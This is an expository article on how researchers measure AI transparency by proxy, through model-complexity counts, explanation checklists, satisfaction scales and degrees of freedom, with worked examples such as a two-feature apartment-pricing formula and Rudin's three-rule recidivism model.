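# Measuring the Transparency of AI Systems by Proxy: Model Complexity, Explanation Checklists and User Satisfaction Scales

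## Why transparency is measured indirectly

Transparency, in artificial intelligence, is the degree to which a person can understand how a system produces its outputs. Hospitals, courts and lenders use machine-learning models (programs that learn from past cases to predict new ones), and the people responsible for the resulting decisions often want more than a good accuracy score. Nobody can measure transparency directly, so researchers who want to compare two systems usually use one of three proxies, which are quantities measured in its place. They count the parts of the model, have assessors grade its explanations against a checklist, or ask users how satisfied they are with the explanations.

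Transparency is hard to measure directly, even in a very small model. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) gave participants a formula that prices apartments on the Upper West Side of New York from two features (the inputs that a model reads). It adds $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, then subtracts $260,000. An apartment with one bathroom and 750 square feet is therefore priced at 350,000 + 750,000 − 260,000 = $840,000. The formula is clearly transparent, since anyone who can do the arithmetic can check the result. But counting its features doesn't establish this, because a sealed copy that displays only the final price has the same two features and is not transparent.

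### Readable models and explained models

The terms in this field are less well defined than their confident use suggests. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complained that papers kept calling models interpretable without defining the word. He distinguished between transparency, which concerns how a model works, and post-hoc explanation, which concerns whatever else one can learn from a model after training, whether or not its mechanism is visible.

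Lipton then distinguished three levels of transparency. A model is simulatable if a person can take the inputs and parameters and, in reasonable time, work through every calculation to the output. It is decomposable if each part has an intuitive meaning, as "$350,000 per bathroom" does. Its training procedure is transparent if the procedure's behaviour is well understood, as it is for linear models, where training provably reaches a unique solution. The apartment formula is transparent at all three levels, but not every linear model is. Nobody could work through the sum in a linear model with several thousand features, and Lipton thought a compact neural network might be more transparent than such a model. Experimenters have since treated simulatability as a matter of degree, defined by how well a person can predict a model's output from its input and what they have seen of the model.

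"Interpretability" has stayed vaguer. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, defined it as the ability to explain or to present in understandable terms to a human, but conceded that explanation itself had no formal definition. (Informally, an explanation is an account, given to a person, of how a model works or why it produced a certain output.) *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still sorts models by Lipton's three levels and calls interpretability an ill-defined concept. Rozario and Čevora (2023), in *Explainable AI does not provide the explanations end-users are asking for*, use "transparency" in a different sense, to mean access, so that a perfectly transparent system is one whose makers share all the code and training data. This sense, disclosure, is best kept separate, because a company could publish everything and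 readers might still not understand why its system priced one apartment above another.

Designers can help people understand a model by building one that people can read directly, such as a formula, or by adding an explanation to an opaque model, such as a neural network with a million weights. An added explanation, such as "the second bathroom raised the price of this house most," may be false of the network. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation is true of the model it explains. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) contrasts it with plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. An explanation can be very plausible without being faithful at all, and the paper suggests that this may be the worst case, as when a judge relies on such an explanation to understand a prediction of reoffending. The paper also argues that people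 cannot judge faithfulness by inspection, since anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation.

Jacovi and Goldberg advise against assuming that a readable model escapes the problem just because its formula is the model. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) give a reason in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, with an example adapted here to housing. Suppose agents advertise each apartment at its true value minus a discount, and the size of the discount is unrelated to the value. The best linear model for predicting the value adds the discount back, dollar for dollar. A reader can see the whole formula and reproduce every output, but will probably still take the large positive weight to mean that bigger discounts mark more valuable apartments. That is wrong, because the weight only cancels the distortion in the advertised price.

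### Factors, outcomes and the property in between

Social scientists have long worked with properties they cannot measure directly. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, call these unobservable theoretical constructs and give examples such as socioeconomic status and teacher effectiveness. Researchers infer them from things they can observe, and every such inference rests on an assumption about how the two are related. For example, researchers who use income to measure socioeconomic status assume that income tracks it, so they misclassify an artist who has a fortune but no salary.

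Bad assumptions of this kind can do a lot of damage. Jacobs and Wallach describe American health-care models used to choose patients for extra care. The models were supposed to identify the patients with the greatest needs, but they predicted future costs. Black and white patients with comparable needs had very different costs because they had different access to care, and in one such model only 18% of the patients selected were Black. The cost figures may have been accurate, but it was a mistake to use them as a measure of need.

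Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues apply the same reasoning to models and their users. They treat interpretability as a latent property that nobody can set or measure directly. It lies between the *factors* that designers control and the *outcomes* that researchers observe. Factors include the number of features, the user interface, and whether the model's internals are visible (they call this last factor "transparency", a narrower use of the word). Outcomes are what people do with the model.

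Their experiments follow this scheme closely. Every participant saw the same apartments, the same eight facts about each one and the same predicted prices. Only the presentation of the model varied, so any difference in behaviour had to come from that. The model used either two features or eight, and its coefficients were either shown or hidden. The experimenters recorded three outcomes. Here *m* is the model's price, *u*ₘ is a participant's guess at the model's price, and *u*ₐ is the participant's own estimate of what the apartment sold for.

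- Simulation error is |*m* − *u*ₘ|. Someone who guesses $900,000 for the $840,000 apartment is off by $60,000.
- Deviation is |*m* − *u*ₐ|, which shows how closely people follow the model. On ordinary apartments less is better, because participants' own estimates were on average less accurate than the model's.
- To see whether people catch errors, the experimenters took the same deviation on apartments that the model prices badly, and there more is better. One had a single bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The formula takes no account of bedrooms and arrives at $1,516,000.

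A clear two-feature model made people better at simulating the model, that is, predicting its output, but no more inclined to follow it. In several of the experiments, visible coefficients made people worse at catching the model's errors. These mixed results may mean that transparency is not a single property, and Lipton had already suspected that "interpretability" names several ideas. If transparency means understanding how a model produces its outputs, simulation seems to be the closest outcome, because following a model and catching its errors also depend on trust, attention and what the user knows about apartments.

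Even simulation has no standard test, as *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) points out. Earlier researchers measured the gap between a person's estimate and the true output, whereas this paper's survey measured the share of multiple-choice questions answered correctly. A person whose estimates are always slightly off does well on the first measure, but their score on the second depends on how far apart the answer options are.

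The three proxies apply at different stages. A complexity count measures a factor, such as the number of features in the apartment formula, which is two whether or not anyone looks at it. A checklist measures the explanation, which is a step closer to the user. Independent assessors read "each bathroom adds $350,000" and judge whether it has the properties of a good explanation, apart from any task a user might face. A satisfaction scale comes last, after a user has received the explanation. It records whether users say they feel they understand, which can look like an outcome. A system can get excellent scores on all three without anyone having tried to predict a price.

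### Three levels of evaluation

How much a study can establish depends on who takes part and what they have to do. Doshi-Velez and Kim sort evaluations of interpretability into three levels on this basis.

The level that needs the fewest resources, *functionally-grounded* evaluation, involves no human participants. The researcher chooses a formal property, such as a complexity count, as a proxy for the quality of an explanation and shows that a method does well on it. Doshi-Velez and Kim accept such work mainly where experiments with people have already shown that the property matters, though they also allow it for immature methods and where human experiments would be unethical. They saw that researchers were often more casual, declaring a class of models interpretable on the principle that one knows interpretability when one sees it, and then optimizing within that class. They also doubted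 that counts can be compared across kinds of model. It isn't obvious, for example, that two features take a reader as much effort to understand as two typical examples.

*Human-grounded* evaluation tests people on simplified tasks. The participants are usually lay people, who are cheaper and easier to find than experts. In forward simulation, participants get an input and an explanation and must produce the model's output. For an apartment with two bathrooms and 1,000 square feet, the right answer is $1,440,000, even if the apartment actually sold for a different price. In counterfactual simulation, participants must say what change to the input would produce a desired output. For example, the $840,000 apartment would need another 160 square feet to reach $1 million. In a binary forced choice, participants see two explanations and pick the better one.

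*Application-grounded* evaluation tests a system with its real users doing their real work, such as brokers setting asking prices. Doshi-Velez and Kim regard success in such tests as strong evidence, and want human-written explanations used as the baseline. Few researchers run these tests. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey of methods for explaining language models, attributes their rarity in its field to the time they take and the need to design a new one for each application.

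Checklists and satisfaction scales fit the scheme less neatly than complexity counts do. A checklist needs human assessors but gives them no task with the model, so it is closest to the forced choice, which Doshi-Velez and Kim describe as a quantitative version of a basic plausibility check. A satisfaction scale can appear in a study at either of the upper levels. Even if brokers filled one in after a week of real pricing, their ratings wouldn't have the authority of an application-grounded result, because that authority comes from how well the brokers priced.

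Explanations can improve users' decisions without showing them how a model works. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a text classifier with fake explanations, which highlight random meaningful words when the classifier is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon learn to distrust the classifier when punctuation is highlighted, and they make better decisions even though every explanation they saw was false. A study of transparency therefore has to test whether people can predict what the model will do, not only whether they make better decisions.

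### Reliability and validity

Whether a proxy deserves confidence depends on two properties. One is reliability, the consistency of a measurement across items, raters or occasions. Jacobs and Wallach cite a New York teacher with more than 26 years' experience whom a scoring model rated at 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next, though teaching ability rarely changes that much in a year. For a checklist, the main concern is whether two assessors give the same explanation the same grade. For a satisfaction scale, it is whether a user's answers to the separate questions are consistent with each other and whether the user would answer the same way a week later, unless they have learned something in between, in which case the score should change.

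The last of these requirements does not apply to every questionnaire. *Psychological, psychiatric, and behavioral sciences measurement scales* (Stefana, Damiani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a scale from an index. The items on a scale should correlate because they all reflect one underlying trait. In an index, each item contributes a separate component, so no correlation is required. A checklist of unrelated virtues is arguably an index, in which case low correlation among its items would not be a flaw.

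Feature counts are reliable, because any rater will get the same number on any day. But a reliable count may not be valid, and it is still an open question whether feature counts measure what they are meant to measure. Researchers test validity in several ways.

| Kind of validity | What researchers check | With the apartment model |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Whether the measure covers the whole property and nothing foreign to it | A feature count is the same for the open formula and the sealed copy, so it misses something important |
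| Construct | Whether scores behave as a theory of the property predicts | If added parts hinder understanding, a measure of understanding should fall when the model grows from two features to eight |
| Criterion | Whether scores agree with an outside result, now or later | Users who report high satisfaction should have small simulation errors |
| Discriminant | Whether scores stay distinct from measures of other things | Satisfaction with the explanation should not just follow how much a buyer likes the price |
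| Known-groups | Whether groups that ought to differ do get different scores | People who saw the coefficients should outscore people who saw only prices |

These kinds overlap, and disciplines draw the boundaries differently. Jacobs and Wallach include content validity and the prediction of outside results under construct validity, which they treat as a matter of degree. Instruments in everyday use do not always come with such checks. *German language questionnaires for assessing implementation constructs and outcomes*, a review of health-care questionnaires, found that only 7 of 31 reported on any aspect of construct validity, including known-groups comparisons.

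Criterion validity matters most for proxies of transparency because researchers can check them against an outside result, such as whether people can predict what the model will do. Doshi-Velez and Kim in effect ask for this check when they call for human experiments before anyone relies on a formal proxy. Agreement between two proxies is a much weaker substitute. Jacobs and Wallach warn that checking one unvalidated measure against another gives a false sense of security, citing two crime-risk scores that agree because both count arrests as crimes. A low feature count and high user satisfaction could agree for a similar reason if users, like the researchers, assume that a short model is a clear one.

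According to *Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (2025), when scores do not predict what they should, the fault may lie in the definition of the concept, in the instrument, or in both. For example, if satisfied users are poor at predicting apartment prices from the formula, the questionnaire may be badly written, or feeling that one understands the formula may be different from being able to predict with it.

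## Counting a model's parts and steps

A structural count is the number of parts in a model, or the number of steps needed to run it once. Researchers tend to confuse this count with the property it is meant to measure. The survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Approaches* (2021) reports that researchers often treat complexity and a lack of interpretability as the same thing, and measure both by the number of rules, the depth of a tree or the number of nonzero coefficients.

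### The main counts

- *Features used* is the number of inputs that can change the output. The apartment formula uses two, even when the listing beside it shows eight facts.
- *Nonzero coefficients* are the weights in a linear model other than zero. Their number can exceed the number of features, since a feature with five categories, such as neighbourhood, usually takes four weights.
- *Rules* are if-then statements, and *terms* are the conditions inside each one.
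- *Leaves*, *path length* and *depth* belong to decision trees. A tree puts each case through a series of tests, such as "more than 1,000 square feet?", until the case reaches a leaf, which holds the prediction. Path length is the number of tests that one case goes through, and depth is the longest path in the tree.
- *Operations* are the arithmetic and logical steps in one prediction. The apartment formula takes four: two multiplications, an addition and a subtraction.

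Even a tiny model's size depends on what is counted. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) prints a complete model that predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years of release. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. For everyone else it predicts no arrest. The model has three rules, five terms and three features. Rudin gives its size as 3 because CORELS, the algorithm that produced it, counts rules.

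Operation counts can also vary by input. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) ran trained models in a version of Python that logged every operation. Each test in a decision tree took three operations: fetching a value, checking whether the input had reached a leaf, and making the comparison. One tree needed 17 operations for an input that stopped after five tests and 32 for an input that stopped after ten. Each logistic regression (a weighted sum converted into a probability) and each neural network needed the same number of operations for every input.

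### The argument from working memory

The usual argument for these counts is that people can hold only a few items in mind at once, and every extra part of a model takes up some of that capacity. On this view, a model with fewer parts is easier to understand and, in that sense, more transparent.

Hardly anyone disputes that working memory is limited, but its capacity is less settled. Rudin puts it at 7 ± 2 items, citing a 1956 paper by the psychologist George Miller with "seven" in its title and a 2010 paper by Nelson Cowan with "four" in its title.

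The premise about extra parts is weaker. Working memory limits how much people can hold in mind at once, but they can work through more than that on paper. Someone pricing an apartment can write down $350,000 for the bathroom before starting on the square feet. Participants in the study by Slack and colleagues did something similar, typing each intermediate result into a box, so an extra part mainly added time. Time also matters for simulatability, but that is a separate argument from the one about memory.

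Parts also differ in difficulty. The last step of a logistic regression raises a number to a power, which most people can't do in their heads, but it counts the same as an addition in a plain tally. Readers differ too, and a broker may take in "two-bed, two-bath" as a single item. Porcedda (2023), in *Interpretability Is Not Explainability*, allows for differences between readers with a formula in which understandability declines as an explanation's complexity rises past the level the user can tolerate. But Porcedda doesn't estimate that level for any user, and chose the curve so that understandability is about 0.9 there. Without data on users, the formula only restates the assumption that complexity hinders them.

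Even if both premises hold, they support only an upper limit on the size of a transparent model, not a ranking of models by size. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) points out that nobody can mentally run a very large set of rules, however simple each rule is. According to *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* (2018), which follows Lipton here, the required simplicity depends on the user, but a difference of a few orders of magnitude in size would settle any disagreement. The premises don't show that a model with three features is more transparent than one with five, because a reader can hold either in mind, and researchers often want to compare small models like these.

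Some researchers assume, without arguing for it, that simpler models are easier to understand. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* limits the depth of its decision trees to "ensure" simulatability, which works only if the limit is low enough for the people concerned. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Approaches* describes a score from 0 to 1 that combines the number of separate pieces of information a person must handle with the extent to which they interact. No human takes part in the scoring, which relies on the "known truth" that fewer features make a model more explainable, although that claim needed testing. Experiments with people have given it mixed support. In the study by Slack and colleagues, participants' accuracy clearly fell as the number of operations increased for decision trees, but not for the other two kinds of model.

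### When the counts disagree

Researchers who accept the argument must still choose what to count, and their choice can reverse the result. For example, two decision trees can each have eight leaves but different shapes. A balanced tree puts every case through three tests. A chain-shaped tree sends one group to a leaf at each test and passes the rest on to the next.

| | Balanced tree | Chain-shaped tree |
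|---|---|---|
| Leaves | 8 | 8 |
| Tests in the whole tree | 7 | 7 |
| Depth | 3 | 7 |
| Average path, if all leaves are equally likely | 3 | 4.375 |
| Average path, if half the remaining cases leave at each test | 3 | about 1.98 |

The chain's average path length of 4.375 is the mean of its eight path lengths, (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6 + 7 + 7) / 8. The two trees have the same number of leaves and the same total number of tests, but the balanced tree is much shallower. Which tree has the shorter average path in use depends on the cases, and the chain does if most of them leave early. A clerk who handles one file at a time might reasonably prefer the chain, while an auditor who has to check every path might care only about the total number of tests.

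These counts all describe running a model, but people also want to ask questions about a model, such as why it refused a particular loan. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) rank types of model by how much computation it takes to answer such questions. Under standard assumptions, they prove that linear models and trees are both more interpretable in this sense than neural networks. They find no clear ranking between linear models and trees, because the order depends on the question. The ranking only measures computation, and a question that takes a computer little work may still be tedious for a person to answer.

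### Rewriting a model changes its counts

A count of a model's parts or steps depends on how the model is written, and there is usually more than one way to write it. Suppose a broker assigns apartments to eight price bands by floor area alone. She can write this as a chain of up to seven comparisons ("under 400 square feet? under 500?") or as a balanced tree that starts in the middle and always takes three. Both put every apartment in the same band. She could also print a table with eight rows, which has no depth and which most people would probably find easiest.

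A rule's complexity score can also change when the rule is rewritten without changing its meaning. Porcedda's measure of a rule's complexity is (*L* / *S*) × (*L* − 1), where *L* is the number of terms and *S* is the number of different features in those terms. A rule with one term scores 0, and repeated terms on the same feature raise the score. One of Porcedda's examples identifies a species of iris by giving a range for each of four measurements of the flower. If each range is one term, the rule scores (4 / 4) × 3 = 3. If we write each range as two inequalities, the rule still identifies exactly the same flowers, but it has eight terms on the same four features and scores (8 / 4) × 7 = 14.

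Designers can game a feature count by combining features. For example, a landlord's model might set a tenant's deposit from ten facts about the applicant, each with its own weight. The designer could add up the weighted facts in advance, call the sum a "risk index", and publish the model as *deposit* = $500 + $40 × *index*. This reduces the feature count from ten to one and leaves every deposit unchanged, but an applicant can no longer see that moving house twice in a year raised hers.

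The index would fail the decomposability test in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), which requires every input to be readily interpretable. Counting inputs cannot show whether each one passes, because that depends on what the reader knows. Merging inputs can also make them easier to understand. For example, home buyers understand floor area better than they would a list of every room's length and width.

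*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) deliberately uses this dependence on description. Its worked example is a small classifier with 64 input features and four classes, two for animals and two for colours. The classifier's complexity score falls from 2,096 to 1,824 and then to 1,744 as the description is refined and separates the part that handles colour from the part that handles animals. The paper uses the lower score as a reason to prefer the refined description. This seems a better use for a structural count than comparing unrelated models, because only the description of the classifier changes.

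### Measures that ignore how a model is written

*Trustworthy AI* (Li, Qi and colleagues, 2021), a broad survey, calls tree depth and rule-set size "naive" measurements that researchers have used as surrogates for explainability. But *Multi-Objective Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (2022) describes the number of features as a popular and often suitable proxy.

Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl (2019), in *Quantifying Model Complexity via Functional Decomposition for Better Post-Hoc Interpretability*, avoid the problem of rewriting by measuring only how a model's outputs depend on its inputs. They split any prediction function into three pieces:

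*f*(*x*) = *f*₀ + [*f*₁(*x*₁) + … + *f*ₚ(*x*ₚ)] + *IA*(*x*)

Here *f*₀ is the average prediction, each *f*ⱼ is the main effect of one feature on its own, and *IA* is the remainder, which is the interaction between features. Two features interact when the effect of one depends on the value of the other. In *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions*, Herbinger, Wright and colleagues (2023) give the example of a bicycle rental model in which the hour of the day has different effects on working days and days off, so a single averaged curve for the hour fits neither kind of day well.

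The split is arbitrary without an extra condition. *Functional Decomposition*, a chapter of Molnar's textbook, gives a deliberately absurd example in which one main effect is 2*x*₁ plus the number of shoes you own. The interaction term absorbs the error, so the pieces still add up to the right prediction. Molnar and colleagues therefore define the main effects using accumulated local effects (ALE). For each value of a feature, ALE takes cases near that value and averages how much the prediction changes when the feature moves a small step. It then adds up these average changes along the feature's range and shifts the resulting curve so that it averages zero.

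They define three measures on this basis.

- *Number of features* comes from a test that needs no access to the model's internals. The researcher takes a sample of cases, replaces the value of one feature with a different value from the data, and counts the feature as used if any prediction changes. Small samples can miss a feature that matters only occasionally. With decision trees for Boston house prices, the estimate was off by 0.28 features on average with 10 sampled cases, by 0.02 with 50, and by nothing with 500.
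- *Interaction strength* is the share of the variation in the predictions that the main effects fail to reproduce: Σ(*f* − *f*ₘₐᵢₙ)² / Σ(*f* − *f*₀)², where *f*ₘₐᵢₙ is *f*₀ plus all the main effects. It is 0 if the model simply adds up separate effects.
- *Main-effect complexity* is the number of parameters needed to draw each main effect with straight segments, to within 5% of its variation. The researchers then average this number over the features, giving more weight to features whose effects vary more. A straight line scores 1.

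The apartment formula scores 2, 0 and 1, which is as simple as a model with two features can be on these measures.

The model *f* = *x*₁ · *x*₂ has no main effects when its inputs are independent and each averages zero. When *x*₁ increases by a small step, the prediction changes by *x*₂ times that step. Since *x*₂ averages zero whatever the value of *x*₁, the average change is zero everywhere, and the main effect of *x*₁ is a flat line at zero. The same is true of *x*₂. The average prediction is also zero, so *f*ₘₐᵢₙ = *f*₀ = 0 and interaction strength is Σ*f*² / Σ*f*² = 1, meaning that all of the model's behaviour is interaction. Main-effect complexity is undefined because its formula divides by the total variation of the main effects, which is zero.

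A person with a calculator can nevertheless run this model in one step. The score of 1 is a warning that plots of each feature's average effect would be misleading, because they would show two flat lines and suggest that neither feature matters. Molnar and colleagues designed the measures to show when such after-the-fact summaries will be short and reliable. The scores are less informative about whether people can follow the model itself.

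Interaction strength also depends on the data. If *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the length and width of a room, the model computes floor area. Suppose each averages 5 metres with a standard deviation of 1 metre. Each main effect is now a sloping line that contributes 25 units of variance, and the interaction contributes 1. Interaction strength therefore drops from the maximum to 1/51, or about 0.02, even though the formula is the same single multiplication.

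The measures also don't always match a reader's impression of a model. On a data set about superconductors, Molnar and colleagues trained a decision tree of depth two, which puts each case through at most two tests. It used three features and had an interaction strength of 0.22. A random forest, which averages the predictions of many trees, used all 81 features but had a similar interaction strength of 0.25, even though a person can read the small tree in seconds and couldn't read the forest. Molnar and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, which arises because the measures ignore a model's structure. For the same reason, the sealed and open copies of the apartment formula get the same three scores. The measures also leave the problem with the landlord's risk index unsolved, since it still counts as one feature or ten depending on whether the researcher varies the index or the facts behind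 it.

Another weakness of interaction strength is that it doesn't reflect how many features interact. A product of two centred inputs and a product of five both score 1, though the second is much harder to picture. *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition* (2022) instead uses the largest number of features in any nonzero term of the full decomposition, which is one for the apartment formula, two for *x*₁ · *x*₂ and five for the longer product. Computing every term is rarely practical, because the number of terms doubles with each added feature. *Multi-Objective Optimization of Performance and Interpretability of Tabular Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2023) counts features, interactions and effects that switch between rising and falling. It acknowledges that a model low on all three can still be complex, and claims only that such a model is much easier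 to summarise.

### Rudin's case for sparse models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, is the best-known advocate of small models, and her case rests only partly on the limits of human memory. She argues that a sparse model, one with few active parts, lets people see how its variables work together and not just one at a time. She also argues that making a model sparse often reduces its accuracy little or not at all, so there is rarely a good reason in high-stakes decisions to use a model that nobody can read and then explain it afterwards.

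Her main example compares the three-rule model with COMPAS, a commercial score based on more than 130 factors that American courts use to predict reoffending. On data from Broward County, Florida, the two had similar rates of false positives and false negatives. A longer questionnaire is also more likely to contain typing mistakes. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake, compared with about 3% of forms with three. This is a good reason to keep models short, but it is unrelated to whether people understand them.

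To find such models, Rudin proposes minimizing

*share of training cases misclassified* + *λ* × *size*

where size is a structural count such as the number of rules or leaves. The constant *λ* is the price of a part. If it is 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only if the rule reduces errors by at least one percentage point. The modeller chooses this price, and nothing in the formula measures what a reader gains from the missing rule.

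Rudin's explanation of why accurate small models should exist is more speculative, and she says it may or may not hold. Finite data usually permit many models of nearly equal accuracy, which together she calls the Rashomon set. If the set is large and varied, it probably includes a simple model. Very different algorithms often perform about equally well, so she suspects that large sets are common.

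In other data, simpler models were less accurate. Molnar and colleagues searched for accurate and simple models to predict the quality of white wine on a scale from 0 to 10. The most accurate model was off by 0.41 points on average and had an interaction strength of 0.64. The best model with no interactions and only straight-line effects was off by 0.58, and the best with seven features or fewer was off by 0.59. Rudin would probably object to this comparison, because she thinks a fixed data set is the wrong test. In her own work on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%, but readable models helped her team find errors in the data and improve the next version, a benefit that would not appear in a single round of fitting.

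Rudin says only that sparsity is often useful for structured data with meaningful features, and that no single definition of interpretability suits every field. A small set of pixels means little to people, so for images she prefers networks that compare parts of a picture with typical examples, such as the head of a particular species of sparrow. She also describes large models that give short reasons. A lender's model might contain hundreds of grounds for refusal, each a brief combination of conditions, but an applicant needs to see only one that applies to her. The model would count as complex by almost any measure of size, yet she could quickly check her own refusal.

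COMPAS is a difficult case for anyone who judges transparency by counting a model's parts. Rudin says its documentation indicates that, despite its 130 factors, it would be interpretable if the company published it. In her view, COMPAS is a black box because the company keeps it secret.

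## Degrees of freedom as a measure of complexity

Statisticians also measure complexity by how strongly a model's predictions follow the data used to fit it, a quantity called degrees of freedom. Strictly, this is a property of the fitting procedure. In hypothesis testing, as *Degrees of Freedom* (2023) explains, the phrase instead describes the distribution of a test statistic. Many people take few degrees of freedom to mean a simple model, and may then be tempted to treat that model as transparent.

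### Efron's definition

Suppose the sale price *y*ᵢ of each apartment is a true value plus random noise with variance *σ*², such as the effect of a bidding war or a seller in a hurry. A fitting procedure takes *n* sale prices and returns *n* fitted prices *ŷ*ᵢ. The statistician Bradley Efron gave the standard definition in 1986:

DF = (1/*σ*²) × Σ Cov(*y*ᵢ, *ŷ*ᵢ)

Covariance measures how much two quantities move together. Suppose the same *n* apartments were sold many times, with new noise in the prices each time, and the model were refitted after each round. A model that ignores the sales and predicts $800,000 for every apartment has zero degrees of freedom, because its fitted prices never move. A model that predicts the average sale price has one, because each price contributes 1/*n* of itself to its own fitted value. Each covariance is then *σ*²/*n*, where *σ*² is the variance of the noise,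 and the *n* covariances add up to *σ*², which is divided by *σ*² to give one. A model that repeats every sale price has *n* degrees of freedom, because each covariance is the full *σ*².

The definition uses covariance because covariance determines how much the error on the training data understates the error on new data. Janson, Fithian and Hastie (2013), in *Effective Degrees of Freedom*, give the short proof. They compare the squared errors on the original prices with the squared errors on a fresh set of prices for the same apartments. The fresh noise is unrelated to the fit, whereas the original noise has already pulled the fit towards itself. When they expand both squares, only that pull is left over:

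expected error on new prices − expected training error = 2 × Σ Cov(*y*ᵢ, *ŷ*ᵢ) = 2*σ*² × DF

Statisticians call this gap the optimism of the training error.

### Least squares, smoothers and ridge regression

Ordinary least squares picks the coefficients with the smallest total squared error. Its fitted values are a fixed matrix times the observed ones, *ŷ* = *Hy*, so the covariance of *y*ᵢ with *ŷ*ᵢ is *σ*² times the *i*th diagonal entry of *H*. The degrees of freedom are therefore the sum of the diagonal, which is called the trace. If the data table *X* has *p* columns and none is redundant, then *H* = *X*(*X*ᵀ*X*)⁻¹*X*ᵀ. Moving the first *X* to the end leaves the trace unchanged, so

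tr(*H*) = tr((*X*ᵀ*X*)⁻¹*X*ᵀ*X*) = tr(*I*ₚ) = *p*

In least-squares regression, the degrees of freedom equal the number of parameters. A formula with a weight for bathrooms, a weight for square feet and a constant has three. This number is also the trace of the matrix that converts the observed values into the fitted ones. The trace gives the degrees of freedom for any other linear smoother too. A linear smoother, such as a moving average, computes each fitted value as a weighted sum of the observed values, with weights that don't depend on those values.

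Ridge regression is the simplest case in which degrees of freedom and parameters come apart. It adds a penalty, *λ* times the sum of the squared coefficients, which shrinks the coefficients towards zero. Its trace is

DF = Σ *d*ⱼ² / (*d*ⱼ² + *λ*)

where the *d*ⱼ are the singular values of *X*, which measure how much the data vary along each of *p* perpendicular directions. With three features, squared singular values of 100, 10 and 1, and a penalty of 10, this gives

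100/110 + 10/20 + 1/11 = 0.91 + 0.50 + 0.09 = 1.5

The procedure follows the sale prices closely along the direction in which the features vary most and barely responds to them along the direction in which they vary least. But a reader working out a prediction still has to read three coefficients and do three multiplications. This remains true if the penalty is raised to 1,000, which cuts the degrees of freedom to about 0.1.

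The lasso is a related method that penalizes the absolute size of the coefficients and sets some of them exactly to zero. Hastie (2008) points out in *Comment* that the number of features left in a lasso model is an unbiased estimate of its degrees of freedom. Degrees of freedom and a feature count therefore agree on average for at least one popular method.

### Best-subset selection

Best-subset selection tries every set of *k* features and keeps the set that fits best. Janson and colleagues use it to argue that degrees of freedom can be a very poor measure of flexibility.

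Their smallest example has two observations and two features, and each feature affects only one observation. The procedure may use only one feature, so it copies the larger observation and predicts zero for the other. If it used both features, it would have exactly two degrees of freedom. With only one, the natural guess is between one and two, counting one for the coefficient and a little more for choosing the feature.

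Now suppose that both true values are 10,000 and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. The observations might be 10,000.3 and 9,999.8, which makes the fitted values 10,000.3 and 0. Slightly different noise would have made them 0 and about 10,000. Because noise of size 1 can move each fitted value by about 10,000, the covariances are very large. Janson and colleagues simulated this case 100,000 times and estimated about 5,630 degrees of freedom. They also proved that the number has no upper limit, since it grows by about 0.56 for each unit added to the true values.

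The same thing can happen in more ordinary regressions. With 50 simulated observations and 15 features, best-subset selection had more than 15 degrees of freedom at several subset sizes, even though the full model has exactly 15. They tried a few random data sets before finding one with such a marked effect, so the example doesn't show how common the problem is. But it does show that more degrees of freedom don't always mean more flexibility, because a full model always fits the training data at least as closely as any smaller version of it. They accept that degrees of freedom still measure optimism correctly.

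This makes degrees of freedom an awkward proxy for transparency, because people often use procedures like best-subset selection to get short, readable models. In the two-observation example, the model with one coefficient would count as thousands of times more complex than the model with two.

The trace is also unreliable for procedures that search. Hastie checked it for a form of boosting, which builds a model out of many small corrections, and found that the trace was far below the true degrees of freedom in both of his examples. The trace formula assumes fixed weights, but boosting uses the outcomes to select each correction.

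### Measurements in neural networks

*Degrees of Freedom in Deep Neural Networks* (Gao and Jojic, 2016) adapts the definition to classification networks. It measures how much the predicted probability of a class changes when its recorded label changes slightly, and adds up these changes over all the training cases and classes. To estimate this sum, Gao and Jojic trained a network, added tiny random noise to the labels, trained it again from the same random seed and compared the two sets of predictions.

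Their first network computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. It had nine parameters but only four degrees of freedom, which they attributed to symmetries among the weights. A simpler explanation may be that two binary inputs have only four combinations, so there are only four probabilities to fit.

*Measuring Neural Network Complexity via Effective Degrees of Freedom* (Zhou and Landsittel, 2026) supports the simpler explanation. Zhou and Landsittel measured degrees of freedom by flipping some of the recorded outcomes between 0 and 1 and retraining. Under a weak penalty, networks with two binary inputs had 3.7 degrees of freedom whether they had nine parameters or 41. A nine-parameter network with two continuous inputs had 10.2. The two nine-parameter networks differed only in their data, and a reader would need the same amount of arithmetic to work through either one.

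On a larger artificial task with 5,000 cases, Gao and Jojic trained networks with one to four hidden layers and found roughly one degree of freedom for every 100 parameters. Among networks with the same number of parameters, the deeper ones had fewer degrees of freedom. The same pattern appeared on handwritten digits and small colour photographs. Weight decay, the neural-network version of the ridge penalty, had a very strong effect on the degrees of freedom in all three data sets.

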